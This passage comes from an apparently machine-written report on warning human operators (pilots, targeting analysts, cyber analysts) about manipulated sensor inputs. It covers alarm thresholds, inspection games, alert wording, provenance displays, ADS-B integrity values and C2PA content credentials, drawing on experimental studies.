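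When a missed attack may kill people and a false alarm only wastes a few minutes, a designer can reasonably treat the missed attack as 500 times worse, and even a warning with a 6% chance of being true is worth giving. But a false alarm can also kill, for example if it leads a missile crew to fire on a friendly aircraft. The designer then has to weigh deaths from missed attacks against deaths from false alarms, and the threshold could be quite high. A designer could also use several levels of warning, each with its own threshold.

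### When the opponent chooses the base rate

All of these calculations assume that attacks occur at a rate the defender can estimate. But Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, include this base rate among the things an intruder can control, by attacking more or less often.

Suppose the defender believes that only one in 1,000 windows in a certain area contains an attack, and therefore suppresses the detector's alarms there. An opponent who works this out can attack that area as often as they like. The detector would still catch 95% of the attacks, but nobody would pass on its alarms, so the defender would keep the same estimate unless they learned of the attacks some other way. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) describes a similar weakness in computer security. If defenders send all their investigators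 to alarms about high-value targets, an attacker can strike moderately valuable ones without needing to hide.

An opponent can choose the time of an attack as well as the place. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) models an attacker who knows the detector's threshold and starts when the attack will do the most damage before the alarm sounds. The defender wants to minimise that damage plus the cost of investigating false alarms. A fixed threshold has to make the detector sensitive enough for the most critical period, which causes avoidable false alarms the rest of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues let the threshold fall in critical periods and rise in quiet ones, and included a cost for each change. In simulations of a water network, this reduced the defender's losses.

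In the model, a false alarm is equally harmful at any hour. That seems fair for engineers who investigate a pump, but for pilots a false alarm is also most harmful during the approach, when they have little attention to spare. The same reasoning may therefore not justify making a cockpit detector more sensitive during the approach, because the break-even probability doesn't change if b and c both double.

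### A small inspection game

Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which one player decides whether to inspect and the other decides whether to break a rule. In a version for warnings, the opponent decides in each time window whether to attack, and the defender decides whether to pass the detector's alarms on to the crew or suppress them. Neither knows the other's choice in advance.

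The defender wants as few wrong turns as possible. With the cockpit figures and the detector that has 95% hits and 1% false alarms, an attack causes an average of 0.60 wrong turns if the defender suppresses alarms, and 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.315 if the defender passes them on. The opponent's payoffs are invented for this example: 1 for an attack without a warning, −4 for an attack with a warning, because it exposes the transmitter, and 0 for holding off.

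| | Opponent attacks | Opponent holds off |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender passes alarms on** | 0.315 wrong turns; opponent gets −3.75 | 0.0027 wrong turns; opponent gets 0 |
| **Defender suppresses alarms** | 0.60 wrong turns; opponent gets 1 | No wrong turns; opponent gets 0 |

The game has only one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone), in which both sides choose at random. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the defender always passes alarms on, the opponent doesn't attack. The defender then has only false alarms to pass on and would do better to suppress them, but then the opponent would do better to attack.

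The opponent's attack rate, x, must make passing alarms on and withholding them equally good for the defender. Passing alarms on prevents 0.285 wrong turns in a window with an attack and causes 0.0027 in a window without one, so x × 0.285 = (1 − x) × 0.0027, and x is just under 1%. At that rate, an alarm has a 48% chance of being true, the same break-even probability as before.

The defender must likewise pass alarms on at a rate, y, that makes neither choice better for the opponent than the other. That requires y × 3.75 = (1 − y) × 1, so y is about 21%.

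*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) points out that, in general, each player's rate in such games depends only on the other player's payoffs. If the opponent lost 8 instead of 4 when exposed, the defender could pass alarms on in about 12% of windows, but the attack rate would stay the same. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% without losing any hits would reduce the attack rate to about a tenth. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) gives a more general version in which an inspector can miss a violation. That version also has a single equilibrium, in which both sides randomize.

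In this equilibrium, the defender suffers nearly 6 wrong turns per 1,000 windows. If the defender could credibly commit to passing alarms on in a random 22% of windows, the opponent would lose by attacking and would hold off. That would leave only false alarms, which would cause about 0.6 wrong turns per 1,000 windows. Passing every alarm on would also deter attacks, but it would cause 2.7 wrong turns per 1,000 windows. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) reports a similar advantage for an inspector who can commit to a random schedule, since the other player then obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. The commitment has to be binding because the defender has a reason to suppress every alarm once the attacks stop.

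### What the game leaves out

The result depends heavily on what the opponent loses when a warning exposes an attack. If that loss is zero instead of 4, attacking is always worthwhile, because a few attacks will get past the detector, and the defender should relay every alarm to the operator. Most of the spoofing that affects airliners seems closer to this case, since the militaries behind it have other targets and are unlikely to stop because airline crews have a better warning. For airlines, recent reports from the region are therefore a better guide to the base rate than the game, which suits an opponent who chooses targets according to how well they are defended.

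The defender may also not know what the opponent stands to gain or lose. Cárdenas and colleagues suggest preparing for the worst case. In one of their examples, a monitor catches 75% of misbehaviour but also flags half of normal behaviour, and misses and false alarms are equally bad. If the defender ignores one alarm in five, the error rate is 40%, however often the opponent attacks. The defender doesn't need to know the base rate, but accepts more errors than necessary if the worst case never happens.

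A fixed hit rate is another simplification, because an opponent can also change the attack to make it harder to detect. In the game Provan and Zhu analysed, the attacker knows the monitors and chooses how to shift the clocks while leaving as little evidence as possible. They show that the defender loses nothing by announcing the design, so such a defence doesn't depend on secrecy or chance.

A detector may do worse in use than in testing, even without an opponent who adapts. Cárdenas and colleagues tuned a simple intrusion detector on two weeks of data and expected a penalty of 0.028 per program run, counting 100 for a false alarm and 850 for a miss. On three other weeks of data the penalty was 0.069, although attacks were rarer. They then chose a setting on the assumption that misses and false alarms could both be more frequent than in the test, and the penalty fell to 0.027.

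Randomly suppressing alarms is probably the greatest practical difficulty. In the equilibrium, the defender withholds about four out of five alarms from crews, although each has nearly an even chance of being true. An airline or air force would probably struggle to defend that after an accident. Randomly choosing which inputs get an extra check would be easier to justify, and it would still leave the opponent unsure where an attack would go unnoticed.

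The game also treats b and c as constants, but real operators learn from each warning. Duke University has a drone simulator that could help measure this. In it, a person supervises several drones at once, and researchers can set how stealthy a satellite-navigation attack is, when and where it happens, and what warnings the drones give.

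## Wording and grading the warning

How much a true warning helps and how much a false one harms both depend partly on the message. In the cockpit experiment by Gontar and colleagues, the controller did not name the suspect instrument. A more specific message might have prevented more errors when the warning was true and caused fewer when it was false.

A warning of manipulation can cover which input is suspect, how strong the evidence is, which recommendations depend on that input, what still works, and what to do first. Operators rarely have time to read all five.

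### What to include when time is short

At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, an operator with two seconds can read at most eight words, and fewer after taking time to notice the message. The warning can therefore give the first action and perhaps name the input. FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance for aircraft manufacturers, calls such alerts time-critical warnings. Each should have its own voice message or tone and its own visual alert in front of each pilot, so that the crew understand it without looking at anything else.

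A bare command is risky when the warning may be false. In an experiment on aircraft icing, Sarter and Schroeder compared aids that displayed the aircraft's condition with aids that displayed a command. When the aid was wrong, people handled the icing worse than they did without an aid, especially if it displayed a command. A two-second warning of manipulation should therefore include a command only if the action is safe even when the warning is false. Abandoning an approach and climbing is usually safe in this way, but ignoring a terrain alert is not, because the position data may be correct and the ground may be close. A missile crew may have no action that is safe either way, so their commanders have to decide in advance how the crew should treat a doubtful track.

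An operator with twenty seconds can also use the exact name of the suspect input and one source that still works. The FAA says a warning of fire in one engine should leave crews no foreseeable way to think the fire is in another. The controller's message to Gontar's pilots would have failed a similar test because it pointed to the aircraft rather than the beacon. The list of working sources needs equal care because operators will rely on it. For example, it shouldn't include an inertial system that a spoofer may have been pulling off course for an hour.

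An operator with two minutes has time to read the evidence and a list of the affected recommendations. That list can be long because so many aircraft systems depend on GPS. Marking each affected recommendation where it appears is better, and also helps an operator who has no time to read a list.

| | 2 seconds | 20 seconds | 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What to do first** | Yes, if safe either way | Yes | Yes |
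| **Which input is suspect** | Name only, if it fits | Yes | Yes |
| **What still works** | No | One source | Every source checked |
| **How strong the evidence is** | No | A word or one measurement | The measurements |
| **Which recommendations depend on it** | Marks on the display | Marks on the display | Marks, with a list on request |

No experiment seems to have tested this allocation, which is a judgement about what the operator can use in the time.

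### Warnings in more than one grade

An ordinary alarm looks the same whether the evidence is overwhelming or barely over the threshold. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested an alternative, the likelihood alarm, which used colours or speech to show how probable a problem was. Participants did a tracking task while watching a four-number display for a signal. The researchers found that likelihood alarms could improve performance on both tasks and didn't necessarily take up more attention.

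Wiczorek and Manzey point out in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014) that the earlier experiment had only four participants and showed a benefit only under high workload. They ran a larger test with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system inspected a container every eight seconds. For half of the participants, every alert was a red alarm that the container's contents were "too high" in molecular weight. For the others, the system divided the same alerts into red alarms and amber warnings that the weight was "possibly too high". In 100 containers, each system gave 68 alerts. The graded system made 16 red, of which 14 were true, and 52 amber, which were true much less often.

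When participants could not check a container, those with the single-level system repaired it after 67% of alerts. Those with the graded system repaired it after 99% of red alarms and 31% of amber warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions overall. Other participants could open a picture that showed whether the container was faulty. With the single-level system, they checked 92% of alerts. With the graded system, they checked 92% of amber warnings but only 37% of red alarms, and accepted the other red alarms without checking. These rates imply about 54 checks per 100 containers with the graded system and 63 with the single-level system, a useful but modest saving. Among these participants, wrong decisions were equally rare with both systems, but people with the graded system completed more orders.

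The result may be harder to reproduce with warnings of manipulation. Participants had learned what the grades meant by practising on 60 containers, with a sound after every mistake, whereas operators often never find out whether a suspected attack was real. Grading also didn't stop people from ignoring alerts. Wiczorek and Manzey say that it moved the problem from alarms to warnings, the lower grade. An attacker who leaves only weak evidence would trigger only the grade that people ignore. A lower grade is therefore most useful when the operator has a quick way to check. Wiczorek and Manzey also cite a 2009 study in which a graded system with a very sensitive first threshold did no better than an ordinary alarm that tended to miss problems.

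### Changing confidence and standing disclaimers

Some aids show their confidence continuously. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots. Each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural network that helped them detect and handle icing. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half also saw its current confidence and how that had changed, and they had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, which is encouraging because hurried people tend to keep the answer they already have.

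However, nobody was falsifying the aid's inputs. If an input were manipulated, a steady confidence line could wrongly reassure the pilot. Once an input is suspect, the display should remove the confidence figure and show how the evidence against the input is changing, for example that the gap between two positions has grown from 1 mile to 4. A presentation for NDIA, the US defence industry association, recommends showing cues about trust only when the user's trust needs correcting. Doing so would also give the operator less to watch.

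The pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability had, in effect, a standing disclaimer. Such notices are common and easy to add, but the evidence that they help is mixed. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to diagnose a fictitious disease by judging which of two colours of cell was more common in a tissue sample. An AI gave advice on 60 samples and was always wrong about the ten that contained one particular mixture. In the first experiment, with 175 students, people misjudged 29% of those ten samples if they had read nothing about the AI's accuracy, 20% if they had read that it was right 80% of the time, and 13% if they had read that it was wrong 20% of the time.

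A general notice that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes seemed to reduce errors in the second experiment, where error rates were about 17% with the notice and 30% without it. In the third experiment, with 243 people, the rates were 32% and 35%, not a significant difference. People who did the task without AI advice made errors on 4% of the same samples.

Vicente and Matute conclude that the notice still protected people after the AI was switched off. Error rates were then 15% for people who had read the notice, 24% for those who had not, and 6% for those who had never had the AI's advice. Only the 24% rate was significantly higher than the 6% rate, but it was not significantly higher than the 15% rate, so the evidence for this protection is weak.

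More than 80% of the people with AI advice in the third experiment said they had noticed errors, and they estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They still followed the AI on many of the samples where it was wrong. A standing disclaimer, like a known error rate, doesn't identify which advice is suspect, but a warning tied to one input can provide that information.

### Warning about the right cases

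A specific warning helps only if it appears in the right cases. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recorded turns from a puzzle in which an AI placed pieces on a person's instructions. Participants said whether they would accept each move. Most could not see the board and had to rely on the AI's message:

| AI's message | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted |
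|---|---|---|
| **Original message** | 78% | 79% |
| **With a precise description of the piece** | 57% | 79% |
| **With description, and doubt expressed on about half of the wrong moves** | 36% | 74% |
| **With description, and doubt expressed when the AI was uncertain** | 50% | 60% |

The expression of doubt had the same wording in the last two rows. In the third row, the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to place it only on wrong moves. In the last row, it appeared when the AI's uncertainty passed a threshold, but this uncertainty hardly distinguished right moves from wrong ones. The AI chose the right piece in only 36% of these turns. Compared with the description alone, the poorly targeted doubt would therefore prevent about four wrong acceptances and about seven right ones per 100 moves. Better wording would not fix this, because the fault is in the detector.

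The precise description also helped considerably, without making people reject correct moves. It let them compare what the AI had done with what they knew. By the same logic, a pilot should find "GPS and radio positions differ by 4 miles" more useful than "GPS may be unreliable". The participants judged recorded moves with no deadline, so the benefit could be smaller in a cockpit.

### Numbers, words and colours

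None of these experiments compares words with numbers for the same warning, so a designer has to rely on related evidence. A number is precise, but the display may already show one for model confidence. An analyst who sees "98% missile launcher" beside "30% chance of manipulation" has to combine the two under pressure. The 30% figure also depends on an uncertain base rate, so it may be much less exact than it looks.

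If the display uses a number, it should probably give the chance that the input is false rather than the chance that it is sound. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the "20% wrong" group made the fewest errors, although the difference from the "80% correct" group was not significant. They also cite work by Kim and Song that found no difference between such framings.

Words such as "possibly" and "likely" are quick to read and easy to say over a radio, but one operator may take "likely" to mean 60% and another 90%. Two or three fixed terms, each with a range that operators learn in training, would reduce this problem. Colours are even quicker to read, though people can tell only a few levels apart at a glance. Wiczorek and Manzey used colour and wording together, so we can't tell from their results which one people responded to.

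*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) cites research suggesting that people choose more cautiously when they see uncertainty expressed in both words and numbers. This caution is useful only if the operator knows which choice is the cautious one.

An explanation of the uncertainty can probably wait for a second screen. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their decisions averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was certain and 5.6 when it was not, and explaining the uncertainty did not change their confidence. But confidence is a poor measure of whether a display works. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that schedulers felt less confident when a forecast showed its uncertainty, and that their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task.

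Most warnings of manipulation should probably give a fixed word for the strength of the evidence and, if there is time, the measurement behind it. A measured difference of 4 miles, unlike a probability of attack, doesn't depend on the base rate of attacks.

### Marking, demoting or withholding the advice

When a recommendation depends on a suspect input, the designer also has to decide whether the display should mark the recommendation, make it less prominent or remove it.

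Marking the advice keeps it available, which makes sense when the evidence of manipulation is weak and the advice is probably sound. But an operator who has read the advice may stay anchored to it, so the mark should appear with the advice or before it. The mark should also cover the whole recommendation. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which marking uncertainty on small fragments of an AI's answer made people agree with the AI more but didn't help them detect errors. Perhaps the unmarked fragments looked verified.

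Withholding the AI's answer prevents anchoring altogether. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked people whether there was an animal in wildlife photographs that an AI had deferred to a human. People did best when they were told that the AI had deferred but not what its answer was. However, the researchers had chosen photographs on which the AI was right only half the time, so its answers were no better than chance and hiding them lost nothing.

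Hiding advice can also cause errors. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes that need different treatments. Clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time with wrong predictions. Replacing those predictions with "the model defers to you" recovered part of the loss. But clinicians then left more conditions untreated than without AI, even though they had confirmed beforehand that the AI could defer whether or not it had predicted the condition. They seem to have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. An analyst could likewise take a missing label on a targeting display to mean that an object is harmless.

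In that study, 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. A manipulation detector's alarms may be right far less often. If only 9% were true, as in the earlier example, withholding advice after every alarm would withhold it for about ten sound inputs for each manipulated one. It is also unclear how withholding some advice affects trust in the rest. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) notes that earlier research on abstention had not measured whether people keep accepting advice.

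Making advice less prominent is a compromise, and the best evidence for it is indirect. In the icing experiment, wrong commands did more harm than wrong status information. The aid could therefore replace a suspect "turn left" with the position reading it was based on, which would probably help more than showing the same command in grey.

A designer could therefore mark advice when the evidence of manipulation is weak, turn commands into status information when it is moderate, and withhold advice when it is strong and the operator has another source. "Not assessed" should appear in place of any withheld advice, and the operator should be able to recall that advice in case the alarm was false.

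### Where the warning belongs in a cockpit

Airliners already have a hierarchy of alerts. According to the definitions quoted by the US Department of Transportation (2013), a warning requires the crew's immediate awareness and immediate response. A caution requires immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory requires awareness and possibly a later response. Under the FAA's guidance, warnings are red and cautions are amber or yellow, and both must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. Advisories can be any colour except red or green.

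These levels rank urgency, whereas the red and amber in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment ranked probability. A pilot who sees amber expects a problem that can wait briefly rather than one that may not exist. A cockpit warning of manipulation should therefore use the alert level for urgency and words for the strength of the evidence.

The right level depends on the phase of flight, and the FAA accepts that some alerts need a higher level at certain times. Suspected spoofing would probably be a caution in cruise, where the crew have time to switch to another source. It would be a warning during a satellite-guided approach in cloud, where the crew may have to climb away at once. An advisory would suit a flight through a region with reported spoofing when the aircraft's own position still agrees with other sources.

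The guidance also allows manufacturers to combine several alerts with one cause into a single higher-level alert. This would suit spoofing, which can set off many messages at once. A visual message has to disappear when its condition ends, so the designer must define that condition carefully. If the condition is "counterfeit signal present", the message could vanish while false data remains in the receiver. "Position not verified" would keep the message on the screen until the crew or the system had confirmed the position.

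### Three messages rewritten

These invented examples assume about twenty seconds in the cockpit and at the targeting display, and two minutes at the cyber console.

| | Poor message | Better message |
|---|---|---|
| **Cockpit, in cruise** | NAVIGATION INTEGRITY ANOMALY. POSSIBLE CYBER EVENT. | GPS POSITION SUSPECT. NAVIGATE BY RADIO BEACONS. GPS is 4 miles off two beacons. |
| **Targeting display** | Missile launcher, 98%. Caution: AI can make mistakes. | OBJECT 14 NOT ASSESSED. Video suspect: impossible change between frames. Compare second drone's video. |
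| **Cyber console** | Log data may be unreliable (71%). | SERVER 12 LOGS SUSPECT. Keep the six marked alerts open. 40 minutes of entries are missing. The rankings of these alerts depend on them. Firewall records cover the gap. |

The cockpit message would be an amber caution with a sound. The poor version could refer to any navigation instrument, and "cyber event" doesn't tell the crew what to do. The better version names the input and an action that does little harm if GPS turns out to be correct. Two beacons agree with each other and disagree with GPS, which is stronger evidence than a disagreement with one beacon. The message does not mention terrain alerts, because a false warning that led the crew to ignore a real "pull up" could kill them.

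The poor version of the targeting message combines a high confidence figure with a standing disclaimer, so the analyst will probably remember the launcher. The better version withholds the label but states that nobody has cleared the object. It also avoids describing the change as "lorry became launcher", which would reveal the label.

On the cyber console, an analyst could read the 71% as the chance that the logs are sound, the chance that they are false, or the detector's confidence in its alarm. The better message gives the measurement instead. An intruder may have deleted the entries that would have put an alert at the top of the list, so the analyst's first step is to keep the marked alerts open. This does little harm if the gap turns out to be an ordinary fault.

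## Showing where the data came from

The rewritten messages point the operator to other sources, such as a second drone's video or a firewall's records. That helps only if those sources don't depend on the suspect input, which an operator can rarely tell from the data alone. A provenance display shows how independent the sources are of one another. A complete one also shows which sensor or person first produced the data, how old the measurement is, what people or software have done to it since, and whether an authentication check succeeded.

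The display should count the data's age from when it was measured rather than from the latest update. A command centre may have updated a track two seconds ago using a radar measurement from a minute earlier, and an airliner flying at 250 metres per second covers 15 kilometres in that minute. Processing steps also matter, because an intruder could alter the data at any of them and because some steps remove the record of where the data came from. For example, a language model may summarise several reports without naming them.

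### Quality indicators on aircraft positions

Aircraft broadcast their positions through automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast (ADS-B), and send quality indicators with them. The Navigation Integrity Category (NIC) gives the radius of a circle that should contain the aircraft's true position, and the Navigation Accuracy Category for Position (NACp) gives the expected size of the error. Higher values mean a smaller radius or error. US rules require a NIC of at least 7, which means a radius of less than 0.2 nautical miles, and a NACp of at least 8.

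Controllers generally don't see these numbers. Air traffic software usually compares them with a minimum and drops or marks any position that falls short. If the values meet the minimum, the controller sees an ordinary aircraft symbol.

This works fairly well against jamming, which tends to lower the NIC. *Wide-Area GNSS Interference Monitoring with CYGNSS GNSS-R Delay-Doppler Noise Floor Observations* (2026) treats a NIC of 6 or less as a sign of degraded navigation, but counts it as interference only when several aircraft in the area report it at once. A single low value may come from a badly equipped aircraft.

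False positions often carry good integrity and accuracy values. Park, Lee and Son (2026), in *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*, searched 607 million position reports from Northeast Asia for positions that jumped away from the aircraft's own track. They found 3,065 such positions during the five weeks in which a notice warned pilots of unreliable GPS around Incheon in South Korea. Of these, 99.5% had a NIC (integrity value) of 7 or more, and 99.7% had a NACp (accuracy value) of 8 or more. So even if every sound position had a good NIC, a good NIC would raise the odds that a position was sound, rather than a jump of this kind, by only about half a percent.

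The aircraft's equipment derives the NIC from the satellite receiver's checks, which consistent counterfeit signals can pass. A forger with a radio transmitter could also broadcast data with perfect values for an invented aircraft, because ADS-B has no authentication. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) calls the lack of authenticated surveillance data the most important gap in protecting collision-avoidance systems.

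Park and colleagues had no independent record of when interference occurred, so they relied on the dates of the notice. But the anomalies match those dates convincingly, with 250 clusters affecting several aircraft while the notice was valid and none in the four weeks before it. The researchers looked for sudden jumps, so the result doesn't cover slow drifts, which would probably leave the indicators just as high.

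Their data also shows why a display should name the ground receiver that picked up a broadcast. Their checks rejected 94% of the 54,309 apparent jumps during the notice. They had designed these checks largely to remove errors caused by the receivers' own clocks, which can make an aircraft flying normally seem to leap forward. A technician who could see that all the jumps came through one receiver would suspect that receiver first.

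### Ratings for intelligence reports

Intelligence services have long rated the source and the information separately. NATO still uses the Admiralty code, a system for doing this that British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. A letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) rates the source's record, and a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable) rates the information. F means the source can't be judged, and 6 means the information can't be. A report marked A5 comes from a source with an excellent record but is probably false, as might happen when an opponent has deceived a good informant.

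People find it hard to use the two scales independently. Baker, McKendry and Mace reported in 1968 that the people assigning the codes mostly chose matching pairs, such as A1, B2 and C3. If the number repeats the letter, the code can no longer show that a good source has passed on something doubtful.

Readers of the codes are inconsistent too. In 1975, Samet had US Army captains compare pairs of coded reports and, in a separate task, give a probability for each code. In about a third of cases, a captain's two answers conflicted or left the preference unclear.

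The wording of the question also affects how analysts interpret a code. In a more recent experiment, 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts rated reports from their codes alone. They rated E1 (bad source, confirmed information) above A5 (good source, improbable information) when asked how likely a report was to be accurate, but reversed the order when asked how trustworthy the information was. The difference in accuracy ratings was small and did not recur among 175 members of the public, though they too rated A5 as more trustworthy. An operator who asks "Can I trust this?" may therefore give too much weight to the source's reputation.

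Some of this inconsistency could come from the people rather than the code. In *Better Together*, 15 raters scored 64 analytical reports against the US intelligence community's standards for reasoning. Individual scores were unreliable despite training, and the paper recommends using at least three raters. Those standards assess an analyst's argument rather than a source, so the result applies only loosely to source ratings. If source ratings also need several raters, the raters have to finish before an operator faces a decision.

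A display for an operator in a hurry should probably spell out the two ratings, for example "Source reliable, information contradicted", instead of showing "A5". Only 62% of the analysts in the experiment said they were familiar with the scales.

### Signed records for images and video

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching a history, called a manifest, to an image or video. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as a set of signed statements about the item's origin, edits and any use of AI, cryptographically tied to the file. Some cameras create a manifest when they take the picture, and editing software can add to it.

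C2PA's guidance for designers recommends four levels of display. The first is an icon showing that a manifest exists and whether it is valid. The second is a short summary of who signed the manifest, when, and how the item originated. The third lists the edits and source material, and the fourth is a specialist tool that lets investigators see everything. The guidance also recommends separating information "Recorded by the capture device" from information "Entered by the creator". This would be useful in a targeting cell, where a location from the drone's own instruments could look identical to one that somebody typed in later.

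Platforms don't yet follow one convention for showing where an image came from. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), from Microsoft, shows the same signed image on several services. LinkedIn displayed an icon automatically, while on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok the label appeared after the user chose to disclose the use of AI. An armed force that gets its displays from several suppliers could have the same problem, and an analyst trained on one display could misread another.

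The standard also has security weaknesses that can let someone falsify a picture's time and location, which are often what a military analyst most needs to know about it. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the location stored in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro. The signature did not cover that part of the file, and a program for checking manifests displayed the false location without a warning. They also replaced the timestamp on an image without detection.

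Golaszewski and colleagues found that programs for checking manifests can contradict one another. Someone had used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved program still reported the signature as valid while another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The researchers say the standard's January 2026 version adopted some of their suggestions, but the April version addressed none of their concerns. A closed network could avoid part of the problem by using one checking program and requiring it to look for revoked certificates.

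Even without these weaknesses, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) says verification could not "establish that the scene itself is true". For example, a genuine camera would still sign a picture of a decoy. The signer can also lie, and *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that attackers can replace a manifest with one containing different statements.

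A missing manifest is even harder to interpret. By July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* had found manifests in 15 of 6,845 sampled images, or 0.22%. Screenshots and most uploads remove manifests. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit in which social media platforms labelled only 61% of test uploads that carried standard signals of AI origin. Images on the open internet usually have no manifest, so a missing one is no cause for suspicion.

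On a military network where every approved drone must sign its video and every relay must preserve the signature, a missing signature means that something has gone wrong. The display could then treat it as a reason for a warning, but only for feeds that the rule covers. An analyst who also uses pictures from social media would need to see whether the rule applies to each feed or picture.

### How people read the marks

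Most experiments on these marks have tested members of the public. The largest recent one, *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* by Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, showed 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway previews of news articles whose pictures had no provenance label, a logo, a short summary or a full record. Compared with no label, the logo raised trust in the news outlet by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, the summary by 0.29 and the full record by 0.50. The gains were slightly larger for outlets that people trusted less.

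People seem to notice and use provenance labels, at least when the labels are as prominent as they were here. But more trust helps only if the content deserves it. None of the images was AI-generated, so the experiment couldn't show whether labels help people tell good images from bad ones. The researchers also filled gaps in the records with details of their own and used placeholder text for the edits. Readers couldn't know this, and their trust still rose, so an opponent might also gain trust by attaching a detailed false record.

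*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, 2023) tested how people respond when provenance records fail. The 595 participants rated nine social media posts, first without provenance marks and then with them. In about half of the feeds, some marks showed that the record was incomplete or invalid. An "invalid" mark reduced trust sharply, more so for posts with accurate claims. If the statistical model used the usual logistic scale, the odds of a higher trust rating were lower with an "invalid" mark than with an "incomplete" one, by 76% for accurate posts and 57% for misleading posts.

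Part of the reason may be that people already distrusted the misleading posts and so had less trust to lose. Feng also assigned the "invalid" mark to particular posts, so the gap could reflect those posts' content. Still, a broken record shouldn't count heavily against a picture when harmless causes are common. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from Arizona's state government that passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Warnings should distinguish an expired record from a picture altered since signing.

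Marking some items also affects how people judge the unmarked ones. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people to judge 24 news posts. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and each half included both true and false claims. One group saw no labels, one saw every AI image labelled, and one saw some labels on the wrong images.

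Compared with the group without labels, people in the groups with labels were better at rejecting false claims with AI images, but they believed false claims with human-made photographs more often and doubted true claims with AI images more. Overall, their ability to tell true claims from false ones fell slightly, from a d′ of 0.47 to 0.41, a barely significant difference. They seem to have treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true, although it described only how the picture was made.

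When some items carry warnings, people may find the items without them more credible, even after the labelling policy has been explained to them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research that found this effect. People's accounts of their own vigilance are also a poor guide. In a study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 67% of the group that saw every AI image labelled said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, though the question may have prompted that answer by asking whether they had.

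A small study by LeeYouk is more encouraging. Fifteen viewers examined posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran, with records of how the creators had made the images. Viewers who approved of the disclosure did not always trust what the image showed, so some of them judged an image's origin separately from its truth. However, the records gave them much more detail than an icon would, and they probably had more time than an operator would.

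### From news readers to operators

These effects would probably differ in size for trained operators. News readers rate an outlet's image with nothing at stake, whereas operators learn a system's marks, use them every day and may find out when they were wrong. The gains in trust that Trattner and colleagues measured also matter little to a targeting cell, which needs better decisions rather than more trust in a sensor.

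The extra trust that news readers give unmarked items is more likely to carry over to operators, because professionals make similar mistakes. The clinicians tested by Jabbour and colleagues seem to have done so when predictions were missing. An operator with seconds to decide also has less time than a news reader to ask why an item has no mark. No experiment seems to have tested this with trained operators working to a deadline, so it remains a prediction.

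A designer can reduce the risk by giving every track or image a short label stating its origin, even if the label is "origin unknown". The labels add some clutter, but they always appear in the same place and need no sound or colour unless something is wrong.

### A track that rests on three reports

Suppose a military air picture shows an aircraft on the basis of three reports:

| Report | How it reached the display | What measured the position |
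|---|---|---|
| **A** | Coastal ADS-B receiver | The aircraft's own GPS |
| **B** | Allied command centre, using the same coastal receiver | The aircraft's own GPS |
| **C** | Radar station | Radar |

Report B is a relayed copy of report A, so the display should count two sources. To get this count, the software traces each report back to its first measurement and counts the different instruments that made those measurements. It should not count a report that it can't trace.

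The effect of counting wrongly depends on whether the sources agree. Suppose the position is as likely to be right as wrong before any report arrives, and each independent source is correct 90% of the time. The probability that the position in reports A and B is right would then be:

| | Counting three reports | Counting two sources |
|---|---|---|
| **Radar agrees** | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| **Radar disagrees** | 90% | 50% |

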